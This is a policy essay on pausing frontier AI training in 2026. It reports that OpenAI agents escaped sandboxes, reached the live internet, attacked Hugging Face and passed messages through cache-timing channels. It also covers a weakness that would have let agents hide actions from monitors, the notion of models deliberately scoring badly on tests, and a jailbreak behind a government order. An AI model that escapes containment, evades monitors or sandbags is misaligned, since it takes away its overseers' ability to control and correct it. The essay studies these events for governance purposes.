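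The second condition required an exception to the pause, because OpenAI used its own agents as the attackers and so had to keep running some of its strongest models with tools. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that these models included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

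The attackers escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also sent messages between supposedly separate machines by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every connection OpenAI had left open after July for logging, performance data and authentication.

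OpenAI repaired what it had found and restarted RL and internal inference on October 1. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This is a weaker claim than having found no route at all. But the test was harder on the defences than ordinary training would be, because researchers had given the attacking agents code and hints, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

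### A measured ability and an observed failure

Only the August 7 restrictions clearly followed from a capability evaluation. They affected one model and let compliant work on it continue. The July and September halts followed incidents and covered many models. This difference in scope makes practical sense because a test result concerns the model tested, while an escape exposes a fault in the environment that every other model trained there could exploit.

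Work also resumes differently after an incident than after a capability finding. Engineers can respond to an incident by finding the gap, closing it and trying to break in again, but a capability finding leaves them nothing to repair, because the model keeps its ability. OpenAI therefore ended the September pause on a particular day, while the security rules for Astra became lasting conditions for working with that model.

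The events of July also showed a weakness in relying on a capability threshold alone. OpenAI described the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High, and Sol agents also took part. A rule that halts training only at Critical would probably have let that model's training continue. Besides ability, the attack depended on the model's persistence, tests with no known solution and weak monitoring, and the threshold measures none of these three.

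The September halt came after an assumption in OpenAI's safety case for its training proved false. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it. A developer that writes down such assumptions in advance can stop when one fails, before anyone suffers serious harm and without having to prove that the model has reached a particular level of ability.

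### The new controls and what they cost

The August work produced a monitoring system with several stages. Software first inspects a model's internal activity at every token. If something looks wrong, other AI systems examine the model's written reasoning, tool use and the full record of what it did. OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

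OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the inference it covers, and the figure varies a lot between jobs. If 100 chips are running monitored models, the monitors need about 20 more. If those 100 chips are half of the company's inference capacity, the monitors need the equivalent of 10 percent of the total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

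OpenAI did not publish the total cost of the pauses. It mentioned "great cost", delays to frontier research, and moving staff to security and alignment. Experts told Forlini that the computation for investigating the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the idle or redirected training computers may have cost far more.

The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research staff on call then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the wording "cannot rule out" does in a capability threshold. It also gives the first decision to the staff on call, who can act much faster than a committee.

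These arrangements only partly worked during the September breach. The monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop did not happen, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone halted the run by hand about two and a half hours after the review began. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

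OpenAI later built a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team to build a working off switch. This addresses the failure of the automatic stop. But the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, so the system would save little time if staff again spent two hours deciding whether to give it.

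OpenAI has also ended live internet access in frontier training. Agents now practise on stored web pages in what OpenAI calls an "offline world". The computers still have outside connections because some monitoring and testing needs them. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company did not explain what those improvements would be.

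In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI presented safety cases and reviews between stages as standard parts of development, and it acknowledged that they slow releases. In September, however, the company had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In the November post, OpenAI also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, but doesn't promise that it will.

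### What the pauses bought

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considered the August pause a good sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Axios reports her argument that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On this view, a pause should be judged by what the developer built during it.

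There is good evidence that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system is useful. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the security alert that led OpenAI to act, while in September the monitors needed at most 15 minutes. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weaker evidence than the September result, because OpenAI had studied the July attack closely and improved its monitors' ability to catch the behaviour involved.

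In August, OpenAI improved its monitoring more than its containment. One stated purpose of the two-week pause was to strengthen the research environments, but an agent got out through a filtering gap about a month after OpenAI announced the pause. Later red-teaming found holes in almost every remaining connected service. OpenAI had therefore resumed RL on its newest models before its research environments were secure, and did not know this because it had not tested them hard enough. The September pause fits Toner's standard of "enough time" better, since OpenAI made restarting conditional on a fix and another round of red-teaming.

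None of this proves that a pause was necessary, because OpenAI could have built the same monitors while training continued. The case for pausing is that agents would otherwise have kept working in an environment with known faults during the repairs. That happened in early July, when testing resumed after a partial fix and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

The Astra finding did little to delay the product. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and launched the model within days. Altman had implied in August that the new limits might not affect the launch, according to mtslive's *OpenAI paces the frontier*. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September 11 Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity.

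The release did not break OpenAI's own rule, because the framework requires safeguards at the Critical level but does not forbid release once the company judges them sufficient. A supporter of threshold pauses could call this a success, since the company found a danger, protected against it and resumed work in under a month. But the quick release shows how little a threshold may restrain a developer that decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also relied on its own judgment that August when it decided that it did not need to pause.

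### What outsiders could check

Outsiders know most about the July incident. OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account when it announced its new safeguards on August 18, and Forlini wrote that this made it difficult to say whether the safeguards were adequate. Eight days later, OpenAI released a detailed report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the alignment problems involved. For Astra, the strongest outside evidence came from AISI in December, three months after the launch. For the two-week RL pause and the largest run, the public has only OpenAI's own statements about what stopped.

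The restarts are also hard to check. OpenAI itself judged in October that its protections were sufficient, as Exame observes. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

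OpenAI also controls when the public learns of an incident. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company withheld news of the hijacking for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training and testing. That may be true, but the public can't judge whether a pause came in time if it hears of incidents late.

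OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause as well as to hurry. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

Toner does not think voluntary pauses are enough. In an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she called the September decision a good one but added that there is no settled science of safe development and that each company weighs the evidence a little differently. She wants independent auditors with access to internal documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have said they will admit such auditors voluntarily, but she thinks this leaves the auditors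 "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She wants the government to certify the auditors, at a minimum, and to give them legal protection.

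## How a government could cap or halt training

In 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. A government that wanted to make those decisions for every developer on its territory would need rules that inspectors could enforce without having to trust the developers. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out four options for the United States. One is a full pause, and the other three slow training without stopping it.

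The group's members agree that a government should slow AI development aggressively once AI reaches a capability threshold they call Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether the government should start now.

### Sending all computation to customers

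The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their chips only to run finished models for outside customers. Running a model does not change its weights, so no training could take place. Any chips that customers did not need would sit idle.

Inspectors would only need to measure the share of computation that serves customers. The AI Futures Project would give this job to independent or government auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

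A company could still prepare for the end of the ban by generating a large stock of training data and continuing to find cheaper ways to run models. But pretraining, reinforcement learning and large experiments would all stop at once, whatever capability level the models had reached.

Safety research that needs chips would stop too. OpenAI ended its September pause after using some of its strongest models to attack its own defences, and a strict 100 percent rule would forbid such tests. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety work, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable, and the rule would no longer be simple. The group therefore treats a full stop as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

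### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A milder rule would divide each company's computation. At least 70 percent would have to serve customers and at least 25 percent would have to go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has been using 50,000 of them for research and training. Under the rule, it could use only 5,000 to make models more capable, and a training run that used to take 60 days would take 600.

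Much safety research also teaches companies how to make models more capable, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether a chip was being used for safety or capabilities work. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with a few exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this computation to improve its products would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would see the full records and could approve further redactions, but they would make sure companies published any advance in capabilities.

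Requiring publication could also make the research worse, because a company may keep its best methods out of the experiments it publishes. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and then raise the share to 25 percent. In its forecasts, the group still assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the computation would, for an effective total of 10 percent.

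Companies could also try to evade the customer share. A company might arrange for an outside firm to generate training data with its model, as an ordinary customer, and then buy the data. It might also train on records of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project proposes forbidding both, and auditors would have to check for compliance.

Because the limits are shares of a company's chips, they also loosen as the company grows. If the company in the example expanded to a million chips, its 5 percent would be 50,000 chips, as many as it used before the rule. The group wants officials to track capabilities with a measure such as Epoch AI's index, preferably with some secret tests, and adjust the shares as capabilities change. Errors in the tests could then make the limits too loose or too strict, and companies would have a reason to train models to score badly. The group thinks auditors could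 probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having other AI systems review the company's work.

Most of the extra time from fixed shares comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research.

### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

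A government could instead bar models from doing or assisting AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after they finish training. A company could sell a new model immediately but could not use it to build a successor until that period ended. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers did, which reverses the usual order. The delay would also postpone any chance for a badly aligned model to sabotage research or pass its aims on to the next model.

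The rule has more effect when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four and a half months. A nine-month-old model is then two doublings behind and can complete tasks a quarter as long as the newest model can. If progress speeds up until each doubling takes half that time, a nine-month-old model is four doublings behind and can complete tasks only a sixteenth as long. The rule therefore slows progress less than fixed shares would at low levels of capability, and more at high ones. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development can support the rule without giving up much, since they should expect it to have little effect.

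This rule would be harder to enforce than one about chips, because auditors would have to look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it was AI research. For example, speeding up a company's training software would count, but speeding up its billing software would not. A company could disguise research as product work, or as testing or safety research if the rule exempted those. The group would like such exemptions but would give them up if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

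The November 30 proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, include a possible shorter wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If capability doubles every four and a half months, a 90-day wait would leave researchers with tools less than one doubling behind the newest model.

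### A ceiling on assessed risk

Computation and the age of models are only rough guides to danger. The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the danger directly, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its combined estimate below a ceiling.

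A company close to the ceiling could slow down, spend more on monitoring, withdraw a misbehaving model, or choose a safer but less efficient way of building models. The rule would slow progress most when the assessors saw the most risk, which the group expects to happen late in the process.

The group illustrates the ceiling with the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. It assumes this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it calculates an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

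The calculation is correct for 18 months. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all 54 is (1 − *r*)^54. Setting this to 0.6 gives *r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.94 percent. The same method gives about 2.5 percent for development at full speed, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by a little over three-fifths.

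But slowing companies down also lengthens the dangerous period. If it lasted 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and keeping the total risk to 40 percent would allow a risk of only about 0.57 percent in each. If the ceiling were 1 percent and every company reached it every month, the total risk would be about 60 percent. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average.

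All of these inputs are assumptions that the group chose only as an example. It says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment will be, and it concedes that 1 percent is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate.

Assessors would learn little from experience, because a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a lower risk estimate is right. If the true risk were 1 percent a month, a company would have an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. At 3 percent a month, the chance would still be 69 percent. METR's existing risk report on several developers gives no such numerical estimates.

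A company could evade the ceiling by persuading the assessors that its work was safe, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to try. Governments could also abuse the ceiling. A hostile official could pressure assessors to give a company he disliked a worse rating, and the bias would be hard to prove. A rule about shares of computation, by contrast, applies equally to everyone.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

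The US government already has some power to act at its own discretion. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Ten days later, a compulsory order from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market.

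The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The two products used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and a more limited release (National Law Review). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both products for everyone. Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

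The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The Commerce Department argued that foreign military-intelligence services might benefit, and Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this concern had a factual basis.

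Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the US government had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt essentially all new releases. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts also demanded that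 the government reverse the order.

On June 26 the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, among other things, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters.

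The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, which suggests the order achieved something. That doesn't show that a worldwide shutdown was necessary, especially since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch.

The order restricted access to the models, not training. Anthropic could have trained a successor throughout, although its foreign researchers would have had to work without the two models for two weeks. Export law also seems a poor basis for stopping a training run. It applies when someone transfers a technology or gives a foreigner access to it, and American staff who train a model on American computers do neither.

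Even the government's power over access was open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The department had not published what level of hacking ability or kind of jailbreak would lead to an order. A developer about to launch a model in mid-June could not tell whether it would be the next to receive one, and more testing would not have helped much without a score to aim for. The developer also could not have estimated how long a ban would last, because no conditions for lifting one had been published. The safest course was to ask permission. On June 26, another developer released its new models first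 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Businesses that used AI models had to plan for sudden losses of service, and National Law Review advised them to find every internal tool that depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Officials can reasonably argue for keeping some discretion, because it lets them act within hours on a danger that nobody foresaw. A written standard takes time to draft and may not cover that danger. But officials can publish criteria once the emergency has passed. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it and add them to an existing export-control category.

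Anthropic later proposed its own threshold in a confidential draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

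Developers could plan around this rule, but it sets a high bar. A finding like OpenAI's in August, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, would probably not count as proof of imminent harm. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

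### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would set up a regular procedure for blocking models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
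|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block | The federal government, with a new Commerce regulator | The federal government, with a new Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary |
| What they could block | Deployment of a dangerous model | Release of any covered model without approval | Release of a dangerous model |
| Evidence | Checks by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Checks by independent organisations | Tests by government evaluators against government standards |
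| Power over training | None | None | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |
| Timing | Once a model appears dangerous | Before each release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Only the SAFE AI Act applies to training. If the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act became law, the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model that could break into practice networks, could keep training it far past the company's threshold as long as it did not release the model. Those two bills would protect the public from a dangerous released model, but not from one that escaped during internal testing, as one of OpenAI's did in July.

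Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. A company would count as a frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model, so the July bill covered companies during training. But the power to halt described in Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026) applied to deployment. Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

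Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect make the Trump administration's existing approach official. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act would require the government to find a reason to step in.

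The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, could grow. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

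CAISI could use these powers to carry out versions of several of the AI Futures Project's options. Computation is an input to development, so CAISI could limit the share that goes to training, and it could restrict automated research by requiring human oversight. But the wording suggests that companies might propose their own bounds, and the strength of the limits would then depend largely on whether officials could reject loose ones. CAISI would also have to write a rule to stop training at a particular capability threshold, because the act itself would not do so.

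The emergency power might stop a training run sooner. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Whether it covers an unfinished model will depend on the final text. Until the other measures take effect, officials would rely on a broad description of danger, much as they did in June, unless Congress or the department defined it more precisely.

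The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much the details of coverage matter. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so it would probably fall outside the bill. To be covered, a system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, Fable 5 would not have qualified three days after its launch.

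The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development directly. According to Kyler, the pause would last until a new federal department had established safeguards. Developers could do little to end the pause sooner, because its length would depend on how quickly the government set up the department and wrote its rules.

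### Staff, votes and time

All of these measures depend on people who can evaluate a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that, with only about five frontier companies, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. A limit on the growth of capabilities would demand even more, because officials would have to measure progress continuously. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI do part of this by tracking how well AI systems develop their successors.

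Government evaluators also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A president who wanted a particular company to succeed or fail might then influence the findings that decide whether it could release a model.

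The bills would also have to pass Congress, where Democrats will take over both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the industry and has encouraged "self-policing" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Democrats would then need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

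Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that could be as serious an obstacle as a veto. If the act became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would also take 18 months at full speed. A law with the same delay, passed when coding became fully automated, could therefore take effect only after the period it was supposed to slow down.

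Outside auditors may arrive sooner. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. Hashim and his co-authors report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. The auditors could gain experience that a regulator would need later, but a voluntary accord gives them no power to stop a training run.

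## How a temporary pause ends

The Commerce Department published no conditions for lifting its June order against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI decided for itself when its September pause could end. Both stops were short, so the lack of agreed conditions for ending them mattered less. A stop that lasted months and bound several companies would need such conditions, because each company would lose money while it waited and would want to know what had to happen before it could resume. Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before, and three of those pauses show what happens when the conditions for ending a pause are vague.

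### Four kinds of time limit

A fixed date is the easiest limit to understand. Rivals can agree to stop for six months without agreeing on any test, and customers can plan around the date. But a fixed pause can end before anyone has solved the problem. Training of Kestrel, the invented model, stopped for six weeks. If its developer had set a four-week pause instead, training would have restarted while the outside team was still attacking the repaired environment. A developer can also wait out a fixed pause without building anything.

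If a pause lasts until a condition is met, its length depends on how quickly the developer does the required work. For Kestrel's developer, faster repairs would have meant an earlier restart. A vague condition makes it hard to tell when the pause should end. The ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 would have lasted until there was broad scientific consensus on safety, and people could argue for decades about what counts as broad. A pause with a condition like this may never end, or it may end when whoever controls it loses patience.

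Officials can also set a date on which the pause lapses unless they renew it, which should force them to review the evidence regularly. Renewal can become a habit, though, because extending a ban is usually easier than debating it again. From 1982 to 2008, Congress blocked new oil leases off much of the US coast by repeating a one-year ban in its annual spending laws. The international ban on commercial whaling, which member countries meant to reassess by 1990, is still in force.

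A set date can shift the burden of proof instead of ending the pause. Until that date, the developer must show that restarting training is safe, and afterwards the government must show that restarting is dangerous. US drug regulation works somewhat like this. A company may begin a human trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold.

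Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 50, and a test puts it at 40, give or take 15. The developer can't rule out danger, so training stays paused. When the burden of proof shifts to the government, it can't prove danger either, so training resumes although nobody has learned anything new. The developer therefore gains by testing slowly, and an official who expects this may order an extension on weak evidence.

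### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a dangerous gene might spread.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or viruses. The group asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third type, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

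This boundary was fairly precise. It depended on what a biologist planned to build, so most people could tell before starting whether it covered an experiment. Paul Berg, who led the group, recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that the group had realised not every conceivable experiment was dangerous. They offered no exemptions, and the narrow scope made exemptions less necessary.

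The letter's condition for ending the pause was much less precise. Scientists were to wait until someone had "better evaluated" the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. But the signatories also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the field a deadline for discussing the question. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared.

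Biologists had still learned very little about the hazards of recombinant DNA by the 1975 Asilomar conference. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that scientists knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help or hinder that survival. But containment had become more promising, because biologists realised that they could breed bacteria that barely survived outside a laboratory. This might make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

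The participants therefore agreed that most of the work should resume, with protection matched to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Biologists could again link animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA, but generally only with weakened hosts and at the second-highest level or above. Some of the weakened strains did not exist yet, so experiments that needed them had to wait. Other work stayed off limits, including experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

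Asilomar replaced one broad question, whether to resume, with many smaller ones that scientists could answer at different times. Its weakness was that many of the people deciding wanted to get back to work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but describes compliance with the moratorium as universal. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so universal compliance here means only that no violations came to light.

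The participants called their risk ratings interim. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned the approach into guidelines in 1976 and has revised them many times since. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them altogether.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism a new or stronger ability, for example by making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape and cause one.

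After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on October 17, 2014 that it would pause new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It stopped existing projects under contract but only asked researchers with existing grants to stop, according to answers it published that November. It could only encourage privately funded laboratories to join the pause.

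Applying the phrase "reasonably anticipated" meant predicting the results of experiments that scientists often run because they don't know what will happen. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be covered, then discussed each one with the researchers. The funding agency decided unclear cases individually.

An agency head could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the moratorium had paused 21 studies and that 10 of them received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The initial list may have been too broad, and the agencies may have sorted it carefully. But the agencies that granted the exemptions had also chosen to fund the work originally.

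Another case shows that even a numerical limit can be hard to enforce when a funder relies on researchers to report their own results. NIH let a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, continue making hybrid coronaviruses during the pause, on condition that it stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year, after the pause had ended, described growth that NIH judged to have met such a benchmark. NIH did not follow up on the report until nearly two years after it was due. According to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, EcoHealth disputed both that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth.

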